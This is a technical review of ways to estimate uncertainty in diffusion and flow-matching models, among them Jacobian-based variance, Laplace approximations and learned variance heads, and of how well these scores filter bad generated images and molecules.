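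This is the main theoretical argument for Jacobian-based uncertainty. The left side depends on the unknown clean image, but computing the right side requires only the network and the noisy input. The same holds for each pixel on the diagonal. If the model instead draws a random sample from the exact posterior, as many reconstruction methods try to do, the expected squared error doubles, so the ranking does not change.

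The formula gives an average squared error, and the error in a single case can be very different. At the input 0.5 in the example, the clean value is +1 in 98.2% of cases, with a squared error of 0.0013, and −1 in the other 1.8%, with a squared error of 3.86. The average is 0.07, as the formula predicts. The covariance is also hard to check because, as Manor and Michaeli point out, a denoising dataset contains only one clean image for each noisy one, and one draw from the posterior is not enough to measure its spread.

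The denoiser must also be exact. For any other estimate $f(y)$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-f(y)\rVert^2\mid y\big] = \mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y)+\lVert f(y)-\mu(y)\rVert^2$$

The second term is the network's own error, which even an exact posterior variance would leave out. Another way of estimating the covariance partly avoids this problem. *Improved denoising diffusion probabilistic models with efficient non-diagonal covariance modeling* (Xia, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that add noise to known images, denoise them, and train a second model to predict the squared errors. This approach would give the same answer as the Jacobian if the denoiser were exact, but with a real denoiser, the second model can also learn where the denoiser tends to be wrong, at least on data like its training set.

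Finally, the input must come from the same process as the training inputs. If the true signal were 3 and the input were also 3, the denoiser would return 1. The squared error would be 4, but the variance computed from its Jacobian would be almost zero. During generation, this condition holds only approximately, because the noisy images come from the model's own earlier steps rather than from real photographs.

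The noise must also be Gaussian with a known strength, although Manor and Michaeli found some tolerance for error in the strength. They gave images with noise levels of 47.5 and 52.5 to a denoiser trained for a level of 50, and the main directions of uncertainty barely changed. If the noise level is unknown, the denoiser's Jacobian equals the posterior covariance divided by $\sigma^2$, averaged over the noise levels plausible for that input. This average still describes a spread, but not the variance at any one noise level.

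### Computing the diagonal

The full Jacobian of a 64×64 colour image has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 150 million entries. Software can avoid storing it by computing Jacobian-vector products. The product $Jv$ is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves in the direction $v$. If $v$ is 1 at one pixel value and 0 elsewhere, the product is one column of the Jacobian, which contains one diagonal entry. Computing the exact diagonal therefore takes one product per pixel value. Ribas and Oliveras Tous did this for 64×64 images, using as much computation per image as about 49,000 ordinary runs of the network. At the same rate, a 256×256 colour image would need the equivalent of almost 800,000 runs.

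Hutchinson's estimator, from 1989, replaces the separate products with a few random ones. One draws a vector $\epsilon$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, computes $J\epsilon$, and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For pixel $i$, the result is

$$\epsilon_i\,(J\epsilon)_i = J_{ii}+\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_i\epsilon_j J_{ij}$$

The first term is the diagonal entry. The other terms are positive as often as negative, so they cancel in an average over many random vectors, or probes. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the probe (1, 1) gives 4 and 3, and the probe (1, −1) gives 2 and 1. Averaging these results gives the diagonal entries, 3 and 2.

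The number of probes needed depends on the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries. With one probe, the variance of the estimate is $\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}^2$, and averaging over $n$ probes divides it by $n$. Images are difficult because neighbouring pixels and colour channels vary together. Xia and colleagues show that the posterior covariance of a partly denoised image can be far from diagonal. The trace is easier to estimate than the per-pixel map because much of the noise at individual pixels cancels in the sum. A score for ranking whole images therefore takes less compute than a map of where each one is wrong.

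Lv and colleagues use 64 probes, which takes 9.2 seconds per sample. Their maps hardly changed with more probes. Ribas and Oliveras Tous compared the estimator with the exact diagonal for six models on several sets of images. With 200 probes, the rank correlation was at least 0.92 in all fourteen combinations of model and image set. They also tested a faster shortcut that uses a single product with a vector of ones. This gives the sum of each row (4 and 3 in the small example) instead of the diagonal, and averaging doesn't correct the error.

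Memory can limit these methods more than time does. For brain volumes of 128×128×128 voxels, every Jacobian-based method that Ribas and Oliveras Tous tried ran out of memory on a 40 GB processor. Using fewer probes would not have helped, because even a single product exceeded the limit. An alternative is to train a network to output the second derivatives directly. Meng and colleagues did this, and on small images of handwritten digits it was up to 500 times faster than differentiating an ordinary model.

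### Directions of uncertainty

A map of variances shows how uncertain each pixel is but not which pixels vary together. Suppose a noisy handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9. The pixels along the top are all uncertain, but they are either all ink or all paper. Manor and Michaeli recover such patterns by computing the principal components of the posterior, the directions in which the plausible clean images vary most.

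Their method starts with a few random images. It multiplies each by a tiny constant, adds it to the noisy input, runs the denoiser, subtracts the original output, and divides by the constant. This approximates a Jacobian-vector product using only ordinary runs of the network. The method then rescales the results, makes them perpendicular to one another, and repeats the process, usually 50 times. Each round amplifies the directions to which the denoiser responds most strongly, until only those remain. For one image patch, this took 2 GB of memory, compared with 12 GB for automatic differentiation, and gave nearly the same directions.

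The components for faces included how far the mouth was open and the colour of a moustache. One component for microscope images showed whether there was a wall between two cells. For the ambiguous digit, the researchers also estimated the distribution along one component from higher derivatives, and found separate peaks at the 4 and the 9. The denoiser's output lay between the peaks, where a true digit was unlikely. The variance alone cannot reveal the two peaks, because a distribution with one broad peak can have the same variance.

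To check the components, Manor and Michaeli compared them with those from a diffusion-based sampler that generated many clean versions of each noisy image. On 100 face images, the two sets accounted for similar shares of the actual error. The sampler needed 50,000 network runs for 500 samples, roughly a thousand times as many as their method needed for five components.

### How trained networks depart from the ideal

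A covariance matrix is symmetric, because pixel A varies with pixel B exactly as B varies with A, and it never assigns a negative variance to any direction. The Jacobian of a trained denoiser can lack both properties. Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, measured the Jacobian of a widely used denoiser for 256×256 ImageNet photographs. It was clearly asymmetric and had a negative eigenvalue, which implies a negative variance in at least one direction. They also trained a small model on artificial data for which they could calculate the true Jacobian, and the learned Jacobian differed from it.

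Training does little to prevent this. It penalises errors in the denoiser's output but not in its slope, and *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models* (2024) notes that nothing in the usual objectives forces the Jacobian to be symmetric. Meng and colleagues also warn that a small training loss does not guarantee accurate higher derivatives. In the two-point example, suppose a network has learned the ideal curve plus a ripple, $0.01\sin(100y)$. The ripple adds only 0.00005 to the average squared error, too small to have much effect on training. But it changes the slope by up to 1 in either direction, and so changes the computed variance by up to 0.25. For inputs near 3, where the true variance is almost zero, the computed variance would be negative at about half of them.

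Random probes can also measure the Jacobian's asymmetry by comparing $J\epsilon$ with $J^\top\epsilon$, which are equal when $J$ is symmetric. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) turns this comparison into a scale from 0 (symmetric) to 1 (entirely antisymmetric). Asymmetry does not directly distort an uncertainty map, because the antisymmetric part of a matrix is zero on the diagonal. But it shows that the network is not the ideal denoiser for any dataset, so the equation relating the Jacobian to the covariance no longer strictly holds.

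Negative values on the diagonal affect the map. Ribas and Oliveras Tous found them at up to 5.7% of pixel values for a class-conditional ImageNet model and at none for two unconditional models. They computed the diagonal exactly, so these values could not be noise from random probes. They set the negative values to zero, and Lv and colleagues do the same when a whole sample's score is negative. This keeps the variances valid, but it ranks the affected pixels or samples as the most certain, even though a negative value is evidence only that the Jacobian is wrong there.

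Even positive values depend on the network as well as the image. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three ImageNet models of increasing quality on the same noisy photographs. The models that generated better images had Jacobians with larger leading eigenvalues, although all three models had nearly the same denoising error. Graikos and colleagues then trained a small model with an extra term that strengthened the Jacobian's response in the direction of the denoising error. Its leading eigenvalues rose, and its FID improved from 59.8 to 54.4.

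If these results were variances, they would mean that the best generator was the least certain about its main directions of variation, with no matching difference in error. A given dataset and noise level have only one true posterior covariance, so at most one of the three models can have it right. A higher variance from one model than from another is therefore weak evidence that its output is worse. Comparing images within a single model avoids this particular problem.

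## Can uncertainty pick out bad generated images?

For a noisy photograph, the posterior variance equals the expected squared error of an ideal denoiser, and researchers can compare a real denoiser's estimate with the original. An image generated from pure noise has no original to compare it with, so researchers need another sign that something went wrong. For most of their scores, they disturb part of the process, such as the noisy image or the network's weights, and measure how much the result changes, either in its pixels or in features that describe what the image shows. In the tests so far, measuring in features instead of pixels has made more difference than the kind of disturbance.

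### Images that fall between clusters

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, explain one kind of bad image and derive a score from the explanation. They call a generated sample a hallucination if it has practically no chance of occurring under the true data distribution $q$, meaning $q(x) < \epsilon$ for a vanishingly small $\epsilon$. By this definition, a hand with seven fingers is a hallucination, but a dull or badly lit picture is not if real data contain pictures like it.

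Aithal and colleagues' simplest experiment used single numbers instead of images. They drew 50,000 training values from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so the training data contained nothing like it. The trained model still produced some values like this among 100 million samples, though fewer when it had more training data. When the researchers moved the third curve from 3 to 4, fewer samples fell into the wider gap. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. The researchers call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

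The in-between values appear because the ideal denoiser is steep. For the signal that is either +1 or −1, its slope at the midpoint rises from 4 to 100 when the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.1. As the noise disappears, the ideal curve approaches a step, which sends almost every sample to one side or the other. A trained network learns a smoother curve, so some samples near the midpoint stay there. When Aithal and colleagues generated samples with the exact score instead of the network's estimate, no in-between values appeared.

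A similar effect appeared in small black-and-white pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated ones did. The interpolation took place in the network's internal representation, where the pictures with two squares lay between a group with a square at the top and a group with one at the bottom. Averaging the pixels of two training pictures would not produce a second square. The training pictures had no errors, so faulty data cannot be the only cause of hallucinations, although the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) attributes them to biases, errors and gaps in the training data.

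The score uses the estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0$, that the denoiser provides at every step. For a sample inside a cluster, the estimate soon settles. Between clusters the denoiser is steep, so small movements of the sample keep changing the estimate. The score is the variance of the estimates over a chosen window of steps:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\,\in\,W}\big(\hat{x}_{0,t}-m\big)^2$$

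Here $W$ is the window, $n$ is the number of steps in it, $\hat{x}_{0,t}$ is the estimate at step $t$, and $m$ is the mean of these estimates. If the data has several components, such as pixels, their variances are averaged.

The sampler computes these estimates anyway, so the score needs no extra runs of the network.

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three bell curves | 95% | 98% |
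| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Pictures of shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

For the last row, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and some of the hands it generated had missing or extra fingers. The researchers labelled 128 generated images, of which 40 had the wrong number of fingers and 88 had five. At the rates in the table, the score would flag 32 of the faulty hands and about 17 of the others, so about a third of the flagged images would have the right number of fingers.

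A larger share of alarms would be false if faults were rarer. If 5% of 1,000 images were faulty, the same rates would flag 40 of the 50 bad images and about 180 of the 950 good ones, so about four in five alarms would be false. The researchers also used different windows for different datasets, taking the last 15 steps for the bell curves and the last 20 for the grid, but a much earlier stretch for the shapes, from step 850 to step 700 counting down from 1,000. Someone with a new kind of data would probably need labelled failures to choose the window and the threshold.

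### Adding the noise again

De Vita and Belagiannis (2024), in *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, disturb the noisy image instead. At a given step, they estimate the clean image, add fresh noise of the same strength five times, and run the denoiser on each version. The uncertainty is the variance of the five noise estimates at each pixel:

$$U_t = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\varepsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_i,\;t\big)\big]$$

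They do this at four steps near the end of a 50-step run and add up the results. This takes 20 extra network runs and no training.

To test the score, the researchers generated 60,000 images, selected 50,000 by uncertainty, and compared their FID with that of a random 50,000 (lower is better). For one ImageNet model, the FID was 7.88 for the selected images and 8.21 for the random ones. In the other five combinations of model, sampler and dataset, selection improved the FID by 0.1 or less. Their table also lists published results for an older method, BayesDiff, but the two sets of results are not comparable because they came from different experiments. For one model, the random baseline was 7.88 in the researchers' experiment and 7.24 in the older one.

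There is a reason to doubt that a high value of this score means high uncertainty. In the single-pixel notation, the noise estimate is $\hat\varepsilon = (y-\mu(y))/\sigma$. Since the slope of $\mu$ is the posterior variance divided by $\sigma^2$, the slope of the noise estimate is

$$\frac{d\hat\varepsilon}{dy} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x\mid y)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A larger posterior variance makes the noise estimate less sensitive, as long as the posterior variance is below the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. A pixel in a plain background has a known clean value, so its posterior variance is zero. The denoiser recovers the added noise exactly, and the noise estimates have a variance of 1. A pixel in a texture has Gaussian clean values with a variance of 0.25. Its posterior variance is 0.125, but its noise estimates have a variance of only 0.25.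 The score is therefore four times higher for the background pixel, which has no uncertainty. For a pixel halfway between two well-separated values, the posterior variance can be several times $\sigma^2$, and the score is high again.

In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) found signs of this reversal when they adapted the method to flow matching. The same algebra applies because the predicted velocity is the estimated clean image minus the current state, divided by the time left. They cut generated ImageNet images into patches and measured how far each patch was from similar real patches. The score's Spearman correlation with that distance was −0.47, and its maps looked largely inverted.

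Two details in the paper by De Vita and Belagiannis also fit a reversal. Their method steers generation by *raising* the score at pixels where it is already high, which lowered the FID by about 1 for each of five models. They also describe the 50,000 images kept in the filtering test as those with the highest uncertainty, although this may be a slip.

### The Laplace approximation and BayesDiff

Other methods vary the weights to represent the posterior over parameters. The most direct method trains an ensemble of networks, but a single large diffusion model can take weeks to train. Jazbec and colleagues describe two variants from 2024 that need less compute. DECU uses an efficient form of ensemble and estimates the uncertainty for a condition, such as a class label. Hyper-ensembles use a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, and address inverse problems such as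 sharpening a small picture. Both require retraining parts of the model, and neither gives each generated image its own score.

Dropout can estimate uncertainty without an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network during generation, but the network must have been trained with dropout. When De Vita and Belagiannis used this uncertainty to filter small generated ImageNet images, the FID was 3.268, compared with 3.289 for random selection.

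The Laplace approximation works on a network that someone has already trained. Near the trained weights $\hat\theta$, it treats the training loss as a quadratic bowl:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is the negative log posterior over the parameters, this bowl corresponds to a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $H^{-1}$. A weight with a curvature of 1 gets a standard deviation of 1, while a weight with a curvature of 100 gets 0.1, because even a small change to it would noticeably worsen the fit.

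The Hessian of a network with 500 million weights has $2.5\times10^{17}$ entries, so researchers usually treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain and keep only the diagonal of that layer's Hessian. In UViT, one of the image models in the tests below, the last layer contains about 18,000 of the 500 million weights. Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that a better approximation might detect bad images better.

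*BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approximation to image diffusion. The last layer is linear, so the estimated noise at a pixel is a weighted sum of features, $\sum_k w_k h_k$. If weight $k$ has variance $s_k^2$, the estimate has variance $\sum_k h_k^2 s_k^2$. Calculating this variance takes almost no extra computation.

BayesDiff then carries the variance from one sampling step to the next. For a sampler without fresh noise, a step has the form $x_{t-1}=a\,x_t+b\,\varepsilon_t$, and the variance follows from the usual rule for a sum:

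$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1})=a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t)+2ab\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t,\varepsilon_t)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t)$$

The covariance takes the most computation to estimate. Kou and colleagues draw ten versions of the noisy image from its current mean and variance and run the denoiser on each. To save time, they update the uncertainty only at some of the steps, and they report that generation then takes at most twice as long as normal. De Vita and Belagiannis estimate that the method needs about 130 network runs for a 50-step image.

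Kou and colleagues also kept the 50,000 least uncertain of 60,000 images. These had a lower FID than a random selection in all four ImageNet settings. For UViT, the FID was 6.81 instead of 7.24, and precision was 0.705 instead of 0.698. When they sorted images into five groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower precision and higher recall, so they were less realistic but more varied.

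They note that their score seems to reflect how cluttered an image is and how clearly its subject stands out. In generated faces, the uncertainty was highest at the eyes, nose and mouth, and in other pictures it followed the outlines of objects. Summing the uncertainty over the whole image therefore gives a high score to any picture with a lot of detail, such as a sharp photograph of a dog in tall grass.

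### Comparing what the images show

Jazbec and colleagues use the same last-layer Laplace approximation but treat the samples differently. Their method, called generative uncertainty, starts from one sample of noise $z$ and works as follows:

1. Generate an image from $z$ with the original weights. This is the image the user receives.
2. Draw five new sets of last-layer weights from the Laplace approximation.
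3. Generate an image from the same $z$ with each set, keeping the weights fixed for the whole run.
4. Convert all six images into features with CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions.
5. Compute the variance $v_j$ of each feature $j$ across the six images, and combine the variances into an entropy.

For a Gaussian with independent features, the entropy is, up to a constant,

$$u(z)=\tfrac12\sum_j\log\left(v_j+\sigma^2\right)$$

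where $\sigma = 0.001$ prevents the logarithm from running off to minus infinity when a feature does not vary at all.

BayesDiff, by contrast, draws a new noise estimate at each updated step and tracks the pixel variance through the sampler. Jazbec and colleagues leave the sampler unchanged and use CLIP features because large pixel differences can be unimportant. If every stripe on a tiger shifts slightly, many pixels change a lot, but the image still shows the same tiger. If one set of weights produces a tiger and another produces a shapeless orange patch, both the pixels and the CLIP features change.

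### Keeping 10,000 images out of 12,000

To compare the methods, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images, each from a class chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000. They kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They used two models, UViT at 256×256 pixels and ADM at 128×128.

They also included two scores, realism and rarity, that do not involve uncertainty. Both compare a generated image with a reference collection of real photographs, using the features of an object-recognition network. A high realism score means the image is close to the real ones, and a high rarity score means it is unusual compared with them.

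The precision figures also give a rough count of the unrealistic images each filter discarded. Precision is based on image features, and by that measure about 39% of the 12,000 UViT images, or some 4,700, were unrealistic. Subtracting the unrealistic images among the 10,000 kept gives the number among the 2,000 discarded.

| Filter | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT (%) | Recall, UViT (%) | Unrealistic share of discarded images, UViT | FID, ADM |
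|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.46 | 60.94 | 73.82 | 39% | 11.31 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.77 | 73.72 | 43% | 11.20 |
| Score sensitivity (De Vita and Belagiannis) | 9.20 | 61.80 | 73.46 | 43% | 11.39 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.14 | 71.92 | 55% | 10.14 |
| Rarity score | 8.37 | 67.21 | 67.76 | 70% | 10.09 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.29 | 69.12 | 86% | 9.76 |

BayesDiff and score sensitivity were barely better than choosing images at random. On UViT, they lowered the FID by about 0.3, while the FID varied by 0.12 to 0.17 between seeds. On ADM, BayesDiff lowered it by 0.11, and score sensitivity did slightly worse than random choice.

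Filtering by generative uncertainty is clearly better than random filtering, with an FID 1.57 lower on UViT and 1.17 lower on ADM. But it is a weak detector of individual bad images. It removed about 1,100 of the 4,700 unrealistic UViT images, compared with about 780 for a random filter, and 45% of the images it discarded counted as realistic. "Realistic" here refers only to the features, so some of those images may have visible faults and some of the "unrealistic" ones may look fine.

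The realism score is much better than generative uncertainty at removing unrealistic images, partly because the test measures precision. Precision and the realism score both depend on how close an image lies to real ones in a feature space, so filtering by the realism score almost directly improves precision. On FID, generative uncertainty did better than the realism score for UViT but worse for ADM.

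The scores also seem to detect partly different faults. The Spearman correlation between generative uncertainty and realism was only −0.27. When Jazbec and colleagues filtered images by the sum of their ranks on generative uncertainty and rarity, the FID for UViT fell to 7.56, compared with 8.26 for realism and rarity. Generative uncertainty can therefore still help a developer who has real reference images.

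Generating five extra images at 50 steps each adds 250 network runs to the 50 needed for the original image. To reduce this computation, Jazbec and colleagues tried a single extra image made in 25 steps, which adds only 25 runs. For ADM, this kept most of the benefit, with an FID of 10.36, compared with 10.14 with all five extra images and 11.31 when images were chosen at random.

The method also worked on a flow-matching model, where the FID fell from 11.80 to 10.48 and precision rose from 61.04% to 64.71%.

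### Clutter and the need for CLIP

Generative uncertainty and BayesDiff start from the same approximate posterior over parameters, so the better result must come from what each does next. Jazbec and colleagues tested this by computing generative uncertainty from pixel differences instead of CLIP features. The highest-scoring images then mostly had cluttered backgrounds and the lowest-scoring had plain ones, as with BayesDiff. BayesDiff had ranked a good picture of a dog among its most uncertain images. The ablation shows only ranked images and reports no FID, but the pattern is easy to see.

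The model's likelihood, the probability density it assigns to an image, has a similar weakness. Jazbec and colleagues kept the 10,000 ADM images with the highest likelihood and got an FID of 11.86, worse than the 11.31 for randomly chosen images. Images with high likelihood tended to be simple, with clean backgrounds.

CLIP encodes a great deal of information about photographs that did not come from the diffusion model. The result therefore shows that variation between versions of the model is informative when a second network is used to determine which differences matter, but not that a generative model's own uncertainty is enough to find its bad images. Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that relying on CLIP limits their method to natural images, since molecules and text have no readily available equivalent. They suggest instead using features from inside the diffusion model, which other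 researchers have found to carry information about an image's content.

### Learning the variance directly

Lao Beyer and Karaman avoid the Laplace approximation. They add an output to a trained flow-matching network, a variance head, which predicts the uncertainty of each component of the velocity. Then they train the network further with the loss

$$\frac{(\bar u-u)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

where $\bar u$ is the predicted velocity, $u$ the correct one, and $\sigma$ the predicted standard deviation. If the prediction is typically wrong by 0.3, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ is 0.3. A smaller $\sigma$ inflates the first term, and a larger one the second.

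Lao Beyer and Karaman want $\sigma$ to measure the network's own error, so that it would be zero for a perfect network. But the correct velocity is an average over all compatible images, and training provides only the velocity $u_c$ towards one particular image. Even a perfect network would miss that target. The expected squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar u-u_c)^2\big]=(\bar u-u)^2+\mathrm{Var}(u_c)$$

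They therefore subtract an estimate of the last term, based on the other images in the training batch. The correction is large during the first tenth of generation, where a batch of 1,024 images recovers about 78% of it. After the first fifth, it is nearly zero, because the noisy state usually fits only one image in the training set and the other images don't affect the estimated average. For most of generation, the head therefore learns the whole squared gap, including variation that would remain even with a perfect network.

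To turn these variances into an uncertainty for the finished image, Lao Beyer and Karaman carry them through the sampler as BayesDiff does, but take the covariance from the Jacobian $J$ of the velocity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t+\Delta t})\approx\mathrm{Var}(x_t)+(\sigma\,\Delta t)^2+2\,\Delta t\;\mathrm{diag}(J)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t)$$

They estimate the diagonal with a single random probe, and using more probes did not noticeably improve filtering. The whole procedure takes 5.8 trillion operations for a 256×256 image, compared with 4.6 trillion for generation alone, 10.3 trillion with BayesDiff and 31.4 trillion with the full version of generative uncertainty.

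According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, adding a variance output to a diffusion model interferes with the fixed Gaussian steps and often makes the samples worse. Lao Beyer and Karaman report that sample quality held up when they added one to a trained flow-matching model and used a loss that protects the mean prediction.

The paper's filtering test used 100,000 images per dataset and removed 10% to 50% of them. Each image's score was the average of its most uncertain 10% of values, to reduce the influence of plain backgrounds. On ImageNet, the learned variance gave a lower FID and higher precision than the paper's flow-matching versions of BayesDiff and score sensitivity. With its default score, the learned variance still gave a worse FID than generative uncertainty.

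They then combined the learned variance with CLIP by drawing several finished images from the predicted mean and variance and measuring how much their CLIP features varied. This version used about a quarter of the computation that generative uncertainty needs. Its FID was better at both ImageNet resolutions but worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. A learned variance and a Laplace approximation are quite different sources of variation, yet they filter about equally well with CLIP, which again suggests that CLIP contributes much of the success.

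The learned variance was more clearly useful for comparing regions. Its correlation with a patch's distance from real patches was 0.54 on ImageNet at 256×256, compared with 0.18 for BayesDiff. Tests like this can't show whether a region marked as uncertain is faulty. Jazbec and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to evaluate pixel-level uncertainty in freely generated images, and mostly look at a few examples.

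In one test, Lao Beyer and Karaman partly noised real photographs and let the model reconstruct them, so they had true values to compare with the results. The share of true values that fell inside the 95% intervals can be calculated from their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between 0.95 and either 1 for a value inside its interval or 0 for a value outside. For the learned variance, the share was about 47% when the photographs were noised halfway to pure noise and 89% when they were noised a tenth of the way. For BayesDiff, it was practically zero at every noise level, so its variances were far too small. However, the test used a competitor's adaptation of BayesDiff, and the size of a Laplace variance depends on settings that the user chooses.

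### Removing rare images along with bad ones

In the 12,000-image test, filtering by generative uncertainty raised precision on UViT but lowered recall from 73.82% to 71.92%. Jazbec and colleagues attribute the lower recall to using a single threshold for all images, which removes more images from classes with higher average uncertainty. They note that classifier-free guidance also improves quality but reduces variety.

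Ranking images within each class would preserve the mix of classes, but the filter might still keep typical members of a class more often than unusual ones. Jazbec and colleagues observe that most of their least uncertain images look like standard examples of their class. Lao Beyer and Karaman generated 1,000 pictures of hens, and the 25 with the lowest uncertainty were mostly close-ups of the head and body against simple backgrounds. The 25 most uncertain showed more distortions but also more varied poses and settings.

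Their correlations with the rarity score provide stronger evidence. They excluded images outside the range of real data. Among the remaining images, the correlation between uncertainty and rarity on ImageNet at 256×256 was 0.40 for generative uncertainty and 0.42 for their own CLIP version. More unusual images therefore tended to have higher uncertainty even when nothing was detectably wrong with them.

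The harm from discarding good but unusual images depends on what the images are for. A service that offers a customer the best of several pictures loses little by dropping one of these. Someone generating training images of rare road hazards could lose the pictures they need.

The benefit also shrinks as the generator improves. On CIFAR-10, where the images were already good, filtering by the learned variance worsened the FID, because the lost variety outweighed the gain in precision. Kou and colleagues saw a similar effect with celebrity faces.

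Lao Beyer and Karaman found the same trade-off when they used the uncertainty to steer generation towards images with low predicted variance. For ImageNet at 256×256 without classifier-free guidance, the FID fell from 23.14 to 18.79 and precision rose, but recall dropped from 0.662 to 0.636. With moderate classifier-free guidance, steering improved the FID only from 5.34 to 5.00. The pictures matched their class more closely, and their backgrounds became simpler. On CIFAR-10, the FID worsened from 2.13 to 2.43.

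## Does it work for molecules, time series and other outputs that can be checked?

In some fields, researchers can check each generated output without judging how it looks. A chemist can count the bonds of every atom in a molecule, and an engineer can simulate a turbine part. These checks give each output its own label or error, which tests on freely generated photographs can't do. The scores in this section also don't use CLIP, so any signal must come from the generative model itself.

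### Small molecules

*Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (Seij, Naesseth and colleagues, 2026) applies the Laplace approximation to two models that generate molecules in 3D. EDM adds noise directly to atom positions and types, while GeoLDM works in a learned, compressed representation. In the main tests, both models were trained on QM9, a collection of organic molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms.

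The researchers generate each molecule with the original weights. At some steps, they also run the denoiser on the same noisy molecule with several other plausible sets of weights $\theta_m$. The score is the variance of the resulting noise estimates:

$$u=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|\,N D}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{n,d}\mathrm{Var}_m\big[\varepsilon_{\theta_m}(x_t,t)\big]_{n,d}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of chosen steps, $N$ the number of atoms and $D$ the number of features per atom. The method uses only the last 100 of 1,000 steps, because earlier steps added little or nothing.

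The main check is a rule of chemistry: hydrogen forms one bond, oxygen two and carbon four. An atom is stable if it has the right number of bonds, and a molecule is stable if all its atoms are. For 10,000 molecules from each model, the Spearman correlations with quality were as follows (negative is better, since uncertain molecules should be worse):

| Quality measure | EDM, uncertainty | EDM, likelihood | GeoLDM, uncertainty | GeoLDM, likelihood |
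|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable molecule | −0.284 | −0.150 | −0.333 | −0.171 |
| Share of stable atoms | −0.305 | −0.160 | −0.334 | −0.178 |
| Valid molecule | −0.212 | −0.100 | −0.266 | −0.147 |

The likelihood columns use the negative log-likelihood, which is high for molecules to which the model assigns low probability. Uncertainty was about twice as strong a signal as the negative log-likelihood.

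The correlations with molecular stability look weaker than they are, because stability is a yes-or-no outcome. Even a perfect score could not reach −1. If a share $p$ of the molecules is stable and $A$ is the AUROC for picking out the unstable ones, then

$$|\rho| = (2A-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

About 82% of EDM's molecules are stable, so the strongest possible correlation is −0.67. A correlation of −0.284 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. For GeoLDM, about 89% of whose molecules are stable, the AUROC is about 0.81. The likelihood has lower AUROCs, 0.61 for EDM and 0.66 for GeoLDM.

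These values are high enough for filtering by uncertainty to improve a batch. Seij and colleagues generated 20,000 molecules with EDM and kept the 10,000 least uncertain. Molecular stability rose by about 10%, roughly the same gain as switching from EDM to GeoLDM, while the share of distinct molecules fell by about 1%.

The score is a poor guide to whether a single molecule is stable. About 3,600 of the 20,000 molecules would be unstable. If 90% of the kept half is stable, the discarded half contains about 2,600 unstable molecules and 7,400 stable ones, so nearly three in four rejected molecules would have passed the check. Anyone who cares only about stability can also check it directly by counting bonds, which takes very little compute. The score would be more valuable if it predicted the results of expensive simulations or laboratory tests. Seij and colleagues cite such simulations and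 tests as their motivation, but their experiments cover only stability, validity and uniqueness.

On GEOM-Drugs, a collection of drug-like molecules with 44 atoms on average, discarding uncertain molecules was no better than discarding molecules at random. Almost no molecule generated for this dataset is fully stable, so filtering could hardly improve stability. But about 19% of the atoms in EDM's molecules have the wrong number of bonds, and the filter did not noticeably reduce that share either.

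The Laplace approximation contributed little. When Seij and colleagues replaced it with random noise of equal size on every weight they varied, the score's correlation with molecular stability weakened only from −0.284 to −0.269. For validity, the noise did slightly better. They conclude that the score measures the denoiser's sensitivity to small disturbances more than Bayesian epistemic uncertainty.

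### Changing the sampler instead of rejecting molecules

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* uses the denoiser's uncertainty to correct the sampler. If a step should add noise with a variance of 1 and the denoiser's uncertainty already contributes 0.1, the sampler can add fresh noise with a variance of 0.9. The paper estimates this uncertainty by running the denoiser ten times per step with dropout, and compares this method with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

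| EDM on QM9 | Stable molecules | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Original sampler | 82.0% | 91.9% |
| Corrected with last-layer Laplace | 82.9% | 93.0% |
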